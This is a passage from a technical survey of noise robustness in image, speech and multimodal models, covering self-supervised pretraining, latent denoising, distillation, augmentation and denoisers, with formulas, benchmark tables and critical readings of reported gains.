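|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 trained only on noisy pictures | 51.0% | 61.6% |
| Denoised, then noisy | 53.5% | 63.7% |
| Denoised, then noisy, with frozen teacher | 55.8% | 65.6% |
| Denoiser kept for training and noisy test pictures | 57.2% | 64.1% |

The method with the teacher gained 4.8 points on noisy pictures and 4.0 on clean ones, so there was no trade-off. A second table gives the method's score on noisy pictures as 54.9%, which would reduce the gain on noisy pictures to 3.9 points. All four models scored far below DINOv2 trained and tested on clean pictures, which reached 79.0%. When the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.4, the gains shrank to 1.4 points on noisy pictures and 1.1 on clean ones.

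Extra training may account for part of the improvement. The final model made 100 passes through the data, like the baseline, but training its teacher took another 70, and the denoiser had to be trained as well. On a smaller, 100-class dataset, the method's lead over ordinary DINOv2 under the strongest noise was 18.8 points after 200 passes but only 2.8 after 1,000. The curriculum therefore seems mainly to speed up learning, which is still useful when computation is limited.

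### Denoising inside a multimodal model

A language model normally learns about images only by learning to predict the text of the correct answer. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (Parikh, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) adds a second training task that combines elements of all three families. The method leaves the images intact but corrupts the vectors that the projector passes to the language model, and trains the model to recover the encoder's original vectors.

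In LLaVA with a CLIP encoder, each picture gives 576 patch vectors. The software selects about 10% of them, mostly from visually important patches, and mixes in noise:

z̃ = (1 − t) · z + t · n

where z is the original vector, n is Gaussian noise and t is a random strength between 0 and 0.15. It replaces another 2%, mostly from less important patches, with a learned mask vector. A small network then reads the language model's internal vectors at layer 16 of 32 and predicts the encoder's clean vector for each damaged patch.

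Training applies three losses to the prediction. The first measures its distance from the clean vector, after scaling both to length 1. The second compares how similar the patches are to each other before and after recovery. The third, a contrastive loss, requires each prediction to match its own patch better than the other damaged patches of the picture. Training adds these losses, with small weights, to the usual loss on the answer. After training, the model runs without the noise or the extra network, so answering takes no additional computation.

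Clean scores rose on 15 of 18 benchmarks for LLaVA with CLIP and on 17 of 18 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with the same training without denoising. For the damaged tests, Parikh and colleagues applied noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions to the pictures of 11 benchmarks. The new method scored higher in every case. These are the averages over the ten benchmarks scored in percent, with damage at severity 5:

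| | Clean | Noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with CLIP, ordinary training | 52.5 | 45.9 | 43.8 |
| LLaVA with CLIP, latent denoising | 53.4 | 48.2 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary training | 75.9 | 49.1 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, latent denoising | 77.7 | 52.0 | 51.9 |

Much of latent denoising's advantage on damaged images was also present on clean ones. For Qwen2.5-VL, it added 2.7 points with blur and 1.8 without. Blur lowered the ordinary model's score by 26.7 points on average and the score of the model with latent denoising by 25.8, so the method prevented only about 3% of the loss. For LLaVA, it prevented about 15%.

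Latent denoising did almost nothing to preserve the ability to read text in blurred images. On TextVQA, blur lowered Qwen2.5-VL's score from 81.8% to 33.9% after ordinary training and from 83.7% to 35.9% after latent denoising, a loss of about 48 points in both cases. In LLaVA, this is probably because the image encoder stays frozen, so the training cannot recover letters that are missing from the encoder's vectors.

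Parikh and colleagues highlight that LLaVA with latent denoising scored 35.3% on MMStar under strong noise, while the ordinary model scored 33.7% on clean images. MMStar has 1,500 questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the 1.6-point difference could be chance. The overall advantage of latent denoising is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in three models with different encoders or language models. However, the tests reuse the same trained models and mostly the same questions, so their results are not fully independent.

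Their tests of the method's parts are another reason for caution. When they left out one or two of the three losses or chose the patches at random, most of the improvement disappeared, and many scores fell below those of ordinary training. The parts may depend on each other that closely, but the same pattern would appear if the researchers had chosen the final settings because they scored well on these benchmarks. Repeating the training with different random seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

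## Self-supervised pretraining on speech, alone and with video

Speech encoders learn from unlabelled recordings much as masked autoencoders learn from pictures. Software hides stretches of the sound, and the encoder predicts what belongs there. The main difference is that a masked autoencoder predicts raw pixels, including any blur or grain, while the best-known speech methods predict which of a limited set of sound categories is missing. This makes it possible to take the category from a clean recording and give the encoder a noisy version, which trains it to cope with noise.

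### Hidden stretches of sound

*wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) works directly on the waveform. A small network turns the 16,000 samples per second into one vector every 20 milliseconds. The software picks 6.5% of the vectors as starting points and hides each of them along with the nine that follow. The stretches overlap, so about 49% of the vectors are hidden, in gaps averaging 0.3 seconds. A transformer then produces an output c for each hidden position, based on the vectors that were not hidden.

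The target comes from a branch that receives the recording without gaps. It rounds each vector to a pair of entries from two learned tables of 320 entries, which allows 102,400 combinations. The loss at a hidden position is

L = −log( exp(cos(c, q) / 0.1) / Σ exp(cos(c, q′) / 0.1) ), summed over the right target q and 100 wrong ones

The wrong targets come from other hidden positions in the same recording, which may affect how the model learns from noisy audio. A steady hum is present in all 101 candidates, so it doesn't offer the shortcut that fixed grain gave contrastive image encoders. A brief sound such as a slamming door still could, but Baevski and colleagues tested neither case.

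After pretraining, the encoder learns from transcribed speech to turn audio into text. With 53,200 hours of unlabelled audiobooks and only ten minutes of transcribed speech, its word error rate (WER) was 4.8% on the clean part of LibriSpeech, a standard set of audiobook recordings, and 8.2% on the harder part. With 960 hours of transcribed speech, pretraining helped more on the harder part, where the WER was 3.3% compared with 4.6% for the same network without pretraining, than on the clean part, where it was 1.8% compared with 2.1%.

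In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) replaced the learned tables with ordinary clustering. They first sorted short slices of sound into 100 groups by their spectrum and used the group numbers as labels. Once the encoder had learned to predict these labels, they sorted its internal vectors into 500 groups and trained it again on the new labels. They argue that consistent labels matter more than correct ones. If the clustering always gives a sound the same wrong label, the encoder can still learn which sounds follow which. Background noise probably makes the labels less consistent, because the same vowel can fall into different groups with and without traffic noise.

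### From waveform to loss with a second voice

*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses HuBERT's training task with a fifth of the recordings corrupted, but still takes the labels from the originals. A ten-second training recording has 160,000 samples.

1. The software cuts four seconds of a man's voice from another recording and draws a ratio r between −5 and 5 dB. At −3 dB, the man's voice is twice as powerful as the woman's. The software multiplies his voice by g = √(P_woman / (10^(r/10) · P_man)), where P is the average power of each recording. If the two are equally loud to begin with, g is 1.41.
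2. It adds his voice to hers between, say, the third and seventh seconds.
3. The first layers turn the mixture into about 500 vectors, of which about 200 contain both voices.
4. The software picks 8% of the vectors as starting points and hides ten from each. Allowing for overlaps, that hides about 57% of them, or 280.
5. A finished HuBERT model processes the woman's recording without the man, and clustering gives each position t a label z_t.
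6. The transformer reads the mixture with its gaps and produces an output h_t for each position. Training compares it with a learned vector e_c for every label c.

The probability of a label and the loss are

p(c) = exp(cos(h_t, e_c) / 0.1) / Σ exp(cos(h_t, e_k) / 0.1), summed over all labels k

L = −Σ log p(z_t), summed over the hidden positions

The formula leaves out a learned matrix that first converts h_t to the size of the label vectors. Suppose there are 500 labels, and at one hidden position the output has a cosine of 0.6 with the right label and 0 with the other 499. The right label then has a probability of 45%, and the loss is 0.81. If the man's voice changes the output so that its cosine is 0.3 with the right label and 0.5 with one of the wrong ones, the probability falls to 3% and the loss rises to 3.5. The next update pushes the encoder toward producing outputs that are less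 affected by his voice.

The encoder can tell which speaker to follow because the second voice never covers more than half of the recording. The loss covers only hidden positions, so the encoder learns to use the surrounding noisy audio to predict what is hidden, and never has to label the noisy sounds in its input.

In what Chen and colleagues call denoising, the added sound is mostly other people's voices. In the two larger training runs, nine out of ten disturbed recordings received a second speaker, and the remaining tenth, or 2% of all recordings, received noise at −5 to 20 dB. The smallest model, WavLM Base, was trained without added noise.

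### What WavLM gains and what it costs

Chen and colleagues also trained WavLM Base without the disturbed recordings, which isolates their effect:

| Error rate | Without second voices | With second voices |
|---|---|---|
| Working out who spoke when | 6.03% | 4.55% |
| Verifying a speaker's identity | 4.91% | 4.69% |
| Words in audiobooks | 6.08% | 6.21% |
| Words in unfamiliar kinds of speech | 43.61% | 42.81% |

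The gains were largest on tasks that resembled the training. Errors in working out who spoke when fell by a quarter, while speech recognition hardly changed. The error rate on clean audiobooks rose by 0.13 points, a difference that could easily change in another training run. With a larger network and 960 hours of transcribed speech, WavLM reached word error rates of 1.8% and 3.2% on the two LibriSpeech test sets, about the same as wav2vec 2.0.

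Pretraining on more varied audio lowered the error rate on unfamiliar speech more than mixing in voices did. WavLM Base+ is the same size as Base but was pretrained on 94,000 hours of audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube videos and parliamentary sessions instead of 960 hours of audiobooks. Its error rate on unfamiliar speech was 38.3%, 4.5 points lower than Base's, while mixing in voices lowered the rate by 0.8 points. Base+ also trained for longer, so not all of its gain comes from the data.

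In meeting-room recordings where two people talked over each other 40% of the time, a recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 12.6% after a speech separation system processed the audio. Adding WavLM Large's vectors to the separation system's input lowered that to 8.5%. Without overlap, WER fell only from 4.5% to 4.2%. There is much less evidence on noise such as rain or traffic, because Chen and colleagues did not measure WER as background noise grew louder.

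### When the pretraining audio doesn't match

An encoder pretrained on audiobooks may later have to process phone calls. Hsu, Sriram and colleagues (2021), in *Robust wav2vec 2.0*, varied the unlabelled audio, the transcribed audio and the test audio separately. For phone calls, the word error rates were:

| Unlabelled audio | 10 hours of transcribed audiobooks | 10 hours of transcribed phone calls |
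|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 36.5% | 18.2% |
| Audiobooks and phone calls | 16.1% | 11.0% |

Adding unlabelled calls to pretraining helped slightly more than switching to transcribed calls. It took about 2,300 hours of unlabelled calls, but these are much cheaper to collect than transcribed ones. All four systems used a language model built from text that matched the phone calls, so a system without such text would probably make more errors.

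Unlabelled audio from the test domain helps because it matches the test recordings, as well as because it adds hours. Hsu and colleagues kept the unlabelled audio at 450 hours, fine-tuned on ten hours of transcribed TED talks, and tested on the harder part of LibriSpeech, which consists of audiobook recordings. WER was 23.1% when all the unlabelled audio was talks, 16.0% when a quarter of it was audiobooks, 14.2% when three quarters was, and 15.7% when all of it was. Apparently the encoder also benefits from some unlabelled audio that resembles the fine-tuning recordings.

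A small sample of the target audio reduces word error rate only slightly. When Hsu and colleagues added ten hours of audiobooks to 450 hours of talks, the rate fell from 23.1% to 21.8%. Adding 960 hours of audiobooks instead lowered it to 13.2%.

The worst failure came from a model pretrained and fine-tuned only on phone calls, which had a WER of 99.6% on TED talks. Adding unlabelled talks to the pretraining data lowered it to 11.0%. A likely cause of the failure is that phone recordings lack high frequencies, so the encoder had never received some of the frequencies in the talks. Fine-tuning the phone-call encoder on ten hours of transcribed talks instead of calls also brought WER down, to 12.1%.

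Adding talks and calls to the audiobooks used for pretraining barely changed WER on the harder audiobooks, from 10.5% to 10.4%. On speeches from the European Parliament, which none of these models had trained on, the same addition lowered WER from 18.5% to 15.4%. Adding only the talks lowered it further, to 14.4%, so not every extra source helps. These collections also differ in vocabulary and speaking style, which makes them only a partial test of robustness to noise.

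### Transcripts at scale

Whisper instead learns to transcribe clips of up to 30 seconds, using 680,000 hours of audio from the web. If an interview recorded on a busy street comes with an accurate transcript, Whisper has to ignore the traffic to predict the words. WavLM learns something similar from artificial mixtures, but the noise and echo in Whisper's training data come from real recordings. According to Shah and colleagues, OpenAI altered the training audio only with SpecAugment, which hides bands of the spectrogram.

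Their Speech Robust Bench compares the two routes. The scores below for noise, rooms and accents are the rise in WER divided by an estimate of how badly each condition degrades the sound. They are not percentages, and lower is better. The last column gives the undivided rise in WER under an attack computed for each recording.

| | Clean WER | Background noise | White noise | Echo and rooms | Accents | Attack (points) |
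|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 53.6 |
| Whisper base | 9.6% | 8.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 30.1 | 88.5 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 11.8 | 11.6 | 69.1 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4% | 15.5 | 16.2 | 26.4 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7% | 19.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 60.6 | 31.1 |

Whisper large-v2 did far better than the self-supervised models in every natural condition, and its WER on clean speech was slightly lower. Model size doesn't explain the gap, because HuBERT XL has about 13 times as many parameters as Whisper base and still did worse in noise and echo.

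The amount of audio may not explain it either. Shah and colleagues found that the hours of training data had only a minor influence across all their models. NVIDIA's Parakeet was trained on about 64,000 hours of transcribed speech, roughly as many hours as the unlabelled speech used to train HuBERT XL, and it was almost as robust to background noise as Whisper.

The remaining explanations are the transcripts and the variety of the audio, which the benchmark can't separate. HuBERT XL and wav2vec 2.0 were pretrained on audiobooks and then fine-tuned to transcribe more audiobooks, so their results reflect the use of audiobooks as much as self-supervision. A fairer test would pretrain an encoder without labels on Whisper's audio and fine-tune it on equally varied transcripts. Hsu and colleagues' results suggest this would close part of the gap.

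The order reverses under attack, with WER rising by 31 points for wav2vec 2.0 and 54 for Whisper large-v2, although neither had adversarial training. Shah and colleagues observe that models that label each moment of sound directly, as wav2vec 2.0 does, resist these attacks better than models that write text word by word. But WER rose by 71 points for a version of Parakeet that also labels each moment, so the design can't be the full explanation.

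### Encoders in current models

Developers of audio-language models have mostly followed Whisper in training on labelled audio, as far as they disclose their methods. *AHELM* notes that Qwen2-Audio builds on a speech recogniser and that most developers reveal little about their methods. Mistral built Voxtral's encoder on Whisper. Alibaba's report on Qwen3-Omni describes an encoder trained from scratch on 20 million hours of labelled audio, mostly speech transcribed by other models. Machine-written transcripts remove much of the labelling cost that once made unlabelled audio attractive.

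Self-supervised pretraining remains useful for languages with few transcripts. Meta's OmniASR models, released in late 2025, scale wav2vec 2.0 up to 7 billion parameters and cover more than 1,600 languages. Scale alone has not made them robust to noise, since room noise at least doubled the largest model's WER in the Amharic tests described earlier.

### Learning from sound and lips together

Noise first covers quiet consonants such as f and s, which look different from each other on a speaker's lips. AV-HuBERT, which Meta introduced in 2022, extends HuBERT to learn from both sound and video of the speaker's mouth. It hides stretches of each and predicts cluster labels for the hidden parts. The labels come at first from the sound alone and later from the model's own combined vectors. Training also uses modality dropout, which removes either the sound or the video at random.

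*Robust Self-Supervised Audio-Visual Speech Recognition* (Shi, Hsu and Mohamed, 2022) adds noise to the sound during pretraining. On noisy TED talks, a recogniser that used only the sound had an average word error rate (WER) of 25.8%, and one that also used the video had 5.8%. In babble, the noise of many people talking, their system had a WER of 14.1% with 30 hours of transcribed video, compared with 28.0% for the previous best audio-visual system with 433 hours.

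The original AV-HuBERT encoder reached a WER of 1.3% from clean sound alone, compared with 2.3% for the previous best system on the same talks. AV-HuBERT had not trained on added noise, so this figure doesn't measure how noisy training affects accuracy on clean speech.

These gains depend on a clear view of the mouth, which a hand, a microphone or an unfocused camera can obscure. CAV2vec (2025) therefore damages the video as well as the sound during pretraining. A student network receives the damaged recording and learns to match what a teacher network computes from the clean one. Its tasks include predicting the teacher's vectors for clean sound from damaged video, and those for clean video from damaged sound. If the lips are briefly hidden, the student has to use the frames before and after. It also learns which sounds go with which mouth movements, even when one of them is unclear.

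This prepares the encoder for channels that are present but unreliable, which modality dropout does not do. The student still learns only from the kinds of damage the researchers chose, so it may not be protected against others.

### EchoDistill: a model that teaches itself

The methods so far train an encoder before it joins a language model. *EchoDistill* (2026) starts with a finished audio-language model and makes two copies. One copy, the teacher, hears the clean recording and never changes. The other, the student, hears the same recording with noise and learns as follows:

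1. The student writes several answers to a question about the noisy recording.
2. For each word of each answer, both copies give their probabilities for that word's position, based on the same earlier words. Only the sound they hear is different.
3. The first part of the loss is the average difference D between these probabilities. It pulls the student towards what the teacher would write.
4. Each answer receives a reward for being correct. Correct answers also get a bonus proportional to exp(−D), so agreement with the teacher counts only when the answer is right.
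5. A second part of the loss makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = average over the words of Σ q(v) · log( q(v) / p(v) ), summed over the vocabulary v

where q is the teacher's probability and p the student's. If the teacher gives "dog" 80% and "cat" 20%, and noise leaves the student at 50% each, D is 0.19 and exp(−D) is 0.82. After training, the researchers discard the teacher, so answering takes no extra computation.

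Only part of this method is self-supervised, because computing the rewards requires known correct answers. On Qwen2.5-Omni, training only to match the teacher raised accuracy in severe noise from 59.3% to 61.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning on noisy recordings reached 60.3%. The full method reached 62.9%, which suggests that about half of its gain needed no labels, though this comparison relies on single training runs.

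The main tests used 3,600 multiple-choice questions, with noise ten times as powerful as the recording (−10 dB). The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| | Music | Other sounds | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | +0.2 | +8.7 | +2.1 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

The average gain is 1.6 points, but it drops to 0.7 without the result from one model on one type of question.

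With EchoDistill, accuracy on clean recordings rose from 76.6% to 77.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the only model fully tested on them. Accuracy fell on two smaller sets, from 72.1% to 70.2% on 470 questions and from 76.3% to 76.0% on 300. The larger test deserves more weight, so EchoDistill seems to reduce accuracy on clean sound little, if at all.

The gain shrinks quickly as the noise weakens. On 1,200 of the questions, it was 6.0 points at −10 dB, 1.2 at 0 dB and 0.1 at 5 dB, and at 10 dB the trained model did 1.3 points worse than the original. Many everyday recordings are towards the less noisy end of that range. For six kinds of noise that were not in the training data, the gain at −10 dB was 2.0 points. On audio degraded by echo, clipping, filtering or compression, the trained model was half a point less accurate than the original on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

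Much of EchoDistill's improvement may come from better guessing based on the question and the options, because accuracy also rose in the paper's control test without sound. The original Qwen2.5-Omni answered 55.0% of the 1,200 questions correctly without sound, only slightly less than its 57.3% with the noisy recordings. After EchoDistill, accuracy rose by 4.3 points to 59.3% without sound, and by 6.0 points to 63.3% with the recordings. Better guessing would also explain why the improvement fades when the answer is audible.

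## Noise augmentation and denoising as points of comparison

Adversarial training with ten attack steps takes about eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and self-supervised pretraining can require tens of thousands of hours of audio. Two simpler defences are to train on artificially damaged inputs (augmentation) and to clean each input before the model receives it. A method that needs more computation or data than these should outperform both.

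### Mixing simple edits

*AugMix* (2019) describes a widely used augmentation method for image classifiers. The software starts with a training picture x and applies short random chains of simple edits, such as rotating it or reducing the number of brightness levels. It averages the results of three chains with random weights and blends the average with the original:

x_mix = m · x + (1 − m) · (w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂ + w₃ · x₃)

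Here m is a random number between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Averaging several short chains of edits adds variety while keeping the picture recognisable, whereas one long chain can quickly ruin it. Variety matters because networks tend to memorise a fixed set of alterations.

The software makes two such mixtures of each picture. The loss then penalises disagreement between the network's predictions for the original, p₀, and for the mixtures, p₁ and p₂:

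L = −log p₀(y) + λ · (1/3) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄), summed over the three predictions

where y is the right label, p̄ is the average prediction and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives "dog" 90%, 60% and 30% for the three versions. The average is 60% and the disagreement term is 0.14. If all three predictions are 90%, it is zero. Each picture needs three passes through the network instead of one.

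### Hidden bands and added noise

SpecAugment, which Google researchers introduced in 2019, blanks out a random set of neighbouring frequency bands and a random stretch of neighbouring time columns in the spectrogram, while the transcript stays the same. In a ten-second recording with 128 bands and 1,000 columns, blanking 20 bands and 100 columns hides about 24% of the cells. The recogniser learns to infer words from what remains, much as in masked pretraining but with labels.

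Real noise fills spectrogram cells with energy that the model can mistake for speech, rather than leaving them blank. Noise mixing prepares a model for this more directly than blanking cells does, by adding a random noise recording to the speech at a random signal-to-noise ratio. This takes almost no computation, and the original transcript or answer remains the training target.

### When the test repeats the training

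Augmentation scores can be misleading if the training noise resembles the test noise. Mintun (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured this resemblance for pictures. The method represents each edit or corruption t by the average change it makes to a network's internal vector φ:

v(t) = average over pictures x of [φ(t(x)) − φ(x)]

The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the smallest distance between the corruption's average vector and the average vector of any sampled edit. A method therefore counts as similar even if only a few of its random edits resemble the corruption.

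The networks did better on a corruption when the augmentation method was closer to it. They were considerably less robust to new corruptions that Mintun chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Training on similar noise is still sensible if a developer knows what to expect, such as telephone audio in a call centre, but the resulting score does little to predict performance on other kinds of noise.

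In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned BLIP-2, an older captioning model, on 4,000 pictures with artificial snow and tested it on 1,000 pictures with snow of the same kind and strength. Its CIDEr score rose from 104.2 to 108.0. Fine-tuning on only 132 random snowy pictures gave 107.8, and 132 that an expert chose with the paper's analysis tool gave 108.1. Since thirty times as many snowy pictures made almost no difference, the model may mostly have learned the style of the dataset's captions. Fine-tuning on clean pictures would show how much of the gain came from training on snow.

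### Why cleaning a recording can hurt

A denoiser that works only from the noisy recording can't add information about what the speaker said. In information theory, this is the data processing inequality:

I(words; denoised recording) ≤ I(words; noisy recording)

where I measures how much information one quantity carries about another. A denoiser can still make that information easier to use, especially for a model that has never trained on noise. But it can also discard faint cues that a model trained on noisy speech has learned to use.

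The simplest of the denoisers in RSA-Bench, noisereduce, shows how this happens. For each frequency band f, it estimates the average level μ(f) and standard deviation σ(f) of the noise. It keeps a cell of the spectrogram only if

level > μ(f) + λ · σ(f)

and sets it to zero otherwise. Suppose the noise in a band averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and λ is 1.5, so the threshold is 1.3. A vowel at 5.0 passes with its noise still attached, while a quiet "f" at 1.2 disappears. If the noise is roughly normally distributed, about 7% of the cells that contain only noise also pass, and these become isolated blips in otherwise silent areas. Natural recordings rarely contain such blips or such sharp-edged gaps, so the encoder has had little chance to learn to ignore them.

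*When De-noising Hurts* (2025) offers the same two explanations, lost cues and unfamiliar artefacts, for its results on medical speech. Under Gaussian noise, cleaning the audio first raised Gemini's normalised WER from 11% to 58%. With other kinds of noise, the harm was smaller but consistent. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) examines the same problem in Bengali and English speech, using SAM-Audio, a newer sound-separation model, to process the audio before Whisper transcribes it.

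Word error rate is also an imperfect measure of a denoiser's effects. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found that recognisers with large-scale noisy training and built-in language models match human listeners better than simpler ones when transcribing enhanced speech. But these recognisers can hide the denoiser's damage by guessing the affected words from context. Spoken arithmetic tests a denoiser more strictly because context rarely reveals a missing digit.

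### Four denoisers in RSA-Bench

Zhang and colleagues placed four denoisers in front of Qwen2-Audio, MERaLiON and Step-Audio 2, in the classroom and pasture scenes. RNNoise, designed for internet calls, uses a small neural network to turn frequency bands up or down, and DeepFilterNet is a newer neural method. The results for Qwen2-Audio with one classroom noise were:

| | No noise | Noisy | Audio-Denoising | RNNoise | DeepFilterNet | noisereduce |
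|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription (WER) | 3.5% | 4.2% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 12.9% |
| Spoken arithmetic | 66% | 62% | 55% | 46% | 44% | 29% |
| Spoken question answering | 79.9 | 78.7 | 78.9 | 79.7 | 81.3 | 76.1 |
| Following spoken instructions | 49.6 | 47.2 | 42.4 | 47.6 | 43.0 | 33.2 |

This noise raised WER by only 0.8 points, so even a perfect denoiser could not have lowered it much. Denoising did not help in heavier noise either. With four pasture sounds, WER was 24.8% without denoising and between 56.9% and 81.4% with it. Across 96 combinations of three models, two scenes, four noise levels and four denoisers, denoising raised WER in 95 and lowered it by 0.01 points in the other. It reduced arithmetic accuracy in all 96.

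The main exception in the table is question answering, where DeepFilterNet raised Qwen2-Audio's score from 78.7 to 81.3. That is higher than the score on undamaged recordings, so removing noise can't be the whole explanation. The scores are consistent with a test of 408 questions, each marked out of five. If so, the gain is equivalent to about 11 answers going from no marks to full marks, which could be due to chance or inconsistent marking.

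In a second exception, which is harder to dismiss, DeepFilterNet improved Step-Audio 2's score for following spoken instructions in the classroom at every noise level, from 53.4 to 62.6 with one source and from 34.8 to 38.2 with four. The model followed instructions better even though its WER rose in the same conditions, perhaps because the denoiser removed sounds that interfered with its processing of the request. In the pasture, however, DeepFilterNet helped only with one source, and with four it cut the score from 35.2 to 12.0.

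Zhang and colleagues conclude that traditional denoisers do more harm than neural ones, but their data don't support this well. In the pasture setting, the neural denoiser RNNoise gave Qwen2-Audio a higher word error rate than the traditional denoiser noisereduce at every noise level. They also describe Audio-Denoising as a wavelet method in one place and a neural network in another.

Training the models on denoised recordings would help show whether denoising hurt accuracy by adding artefacts or by removing necessary cues. If accuracy recovered, the artefacts were probably the cause, and if not, the missing cues probably were. RSA-Bench tested denoising only with models that had not been trained for it, but Lu and colleagues' image denoiser did help an encoder that had trained on its output.

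### Restoring a picture's vectors or learning to read damaged ones

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Feature Fidelity*, ran a similar test on pictures, but cleaned the encoder's vectors instead of the pixels. They connected a DINOv3 encoder to LLaVA-1.5 and three other models through a small network called a readout, which does the projector's job. They then tried two remedies. A restoration module learned to turn the vectors of a damaged picture, z̃, into those of the clean one, z, by minimising

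λ₁ · ‖R(z̃) − z‖² + λ₂ · (1 − cos(R(z̃), z))

Adaptation left the vectors alone and continued training the readout on both clean and damaged pictures. It is noise augmentation applied to one small part of the model. The encoder and language model stayed frozen throughout. On GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, LLaVA's accuracy on blurred pictures was:

| Blur radius | Neither | Restoration | Adaptation | Both |
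|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pixel | 59.3% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 59.8% |
| 2 pixels | 59.8% | 59.8% | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| 4 pixels | 55.3% | 54.6% | 56.1% | 56.5% |

Most of the differences in the last row are too small to interpret. Zhu and colleagues give 95% ranges of about ±0.2 to ±0.3 points for comparisons between methods across all 30,000 GQA answers. The strong-blur row probably uses about 2,000 questions, which would widen those ranges by a factor of √15, to between ±0.7 and ±1.1 points. The 0.6-point loss from restoration alone and the 0.4 points that restoration adds to adaptation are both within that error. The 0.8-point gain from adaptation alone is borderline, and only the 1.8-point gain from adding adaptation to restoration is clearly larger than the error.

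The wider results are stronger evidence for adaptation. Across four models and nine benchmarks, adaptation raised the score on unrestored vectors in 34 of 36 cases. Adding restoration improved on adaptation alone in only 10 of the 36.

Even so, much of the benefit of adaptation may come from extra training rather than from the damaged pictures. With restored vectors, further training the readout on clean pictures alone raised GQA accuracy from 58.8% to 59.4%, and including damaged ones raised it to 59.7%. Clean pictures alone therefore produced most of the gain. Zhu and colleagues did not run this clean-only control for unrestored vectors.

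The results are also limited evidence against restoration, because neither module restored the vectors well enough to show what a good restoration would achieve. On a sample of GQA pictures, the main module lowered their cosine similarity to the clean vectors from 0.988 to 0.894. A second module, trained on general photographs, brought vectors closer to the clean ones but reduced the squared error by only 3% on ImageNet. With the original readout, scores using the second module were slightly higher on two benchmarks and lower on five.

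### Close to the clean vector but still unreadable

In *Robust Vision-Language Models via Manifold-Adversarial Adapters*, Li, Xiao and colleagues argue that moving a corrected vector closer to the clean one isn't enough, because it can still fall outside the range the language model has learned to process. Their method inserts small trainable modules, called adapters, into a frozen encoder. According to the abstract, the adapters are trained to produce vectors that match those of the clean picture and stay within the range of clean vectors in general. The abstract reports consistent gains over strong baselines without a separate restoration system.

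*On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) provides some evidence against that explanation. It moves the internal vectors of a damaged picture in a straight line towards those of the clean picture:

y(α) = (1 − α) · damaged + α · clean

Accuracy at the intermediate steps suggests that the language model could still use the intermediate vectors. But the test covers only one model and one kind of damage, and it uses the clean image to find the right direction. A restoration module has to estimate that direction, and could produce a vector that is just as close to the clean one but that the language model can't use.

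### Cleaning the picture and the question

*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* (WACV 2026) describes a method for cleaning both images and questions. A set of denoisers handles 18 kinds of image damage, and a "prompted" denoiser rewrites questions such as "where r the 2 blue lego figures in the pic?" in standard English. Overall accuracy rose by up to 5.5%.

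Cleaning the question seems to account for much of this. The supplement lists the best setup for each of five vision-language models. All five clean the question, but only those for Janus-Pro and Idefics2 also clean the picture. LLaVA-1.6, the one model with a standard CLIP encoder, did best with the damaged picture, as did Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The image denoisers also had an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use, because they were trained on the same 18 kinds of damage used in the test. Training them took only about three days in total, but their quality varied. With the best denoiser, the typical pixel error was 0.03 on a 0-to-1 scale for defocus blur and 0.11 for elastic distortion. Image denoising improved Gemini's performance on images with rain but badly hurt it on images with elastic distortion, where a denoiser has to move detail back into place rather than remove something.

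### Comparisons on the same model

Few of these studies directly compare augmentation with the more compute-intensive defences on the same multimodal model. EchoDistill does so for sound, where ordinary fine-tuning on noisy recordings did about a point worse than training the model to imitate a teacher without labels. Parikh and colleagues compared latent denoising mainly with ordinary training, so their results don't show whether blurring some of the training images would have worked as well.

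The lack of comparisons with noise augmentation in multimodal models matters most for adversarial training. Kireev and colleagues compared adversarial training with Gaussian noise augmentation, but on small classifiers. Malik and colleagues compared adversarially trained encoders with ordinary CLIP in LLaVA, but did not test a CLIP encoder fine-tuned on noisy images.

A small change to FARE would provide a fair comparison. Instead of searching for the worst perturbation, its loss would average over random natural damage c:

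L = average over c of ‖φ(c(x)) − φ₀(x)‖²

Everything else could stay the same, including the pictures and the frozen copy of CLIP, φ₀. Without the ten attack steps, the same amount of computation would be enough to train on roughly ten times as many pictures. The test would have to include kinds of damage that were left out of training, since otherwise the overlap between training and test damage would favour augmentation.
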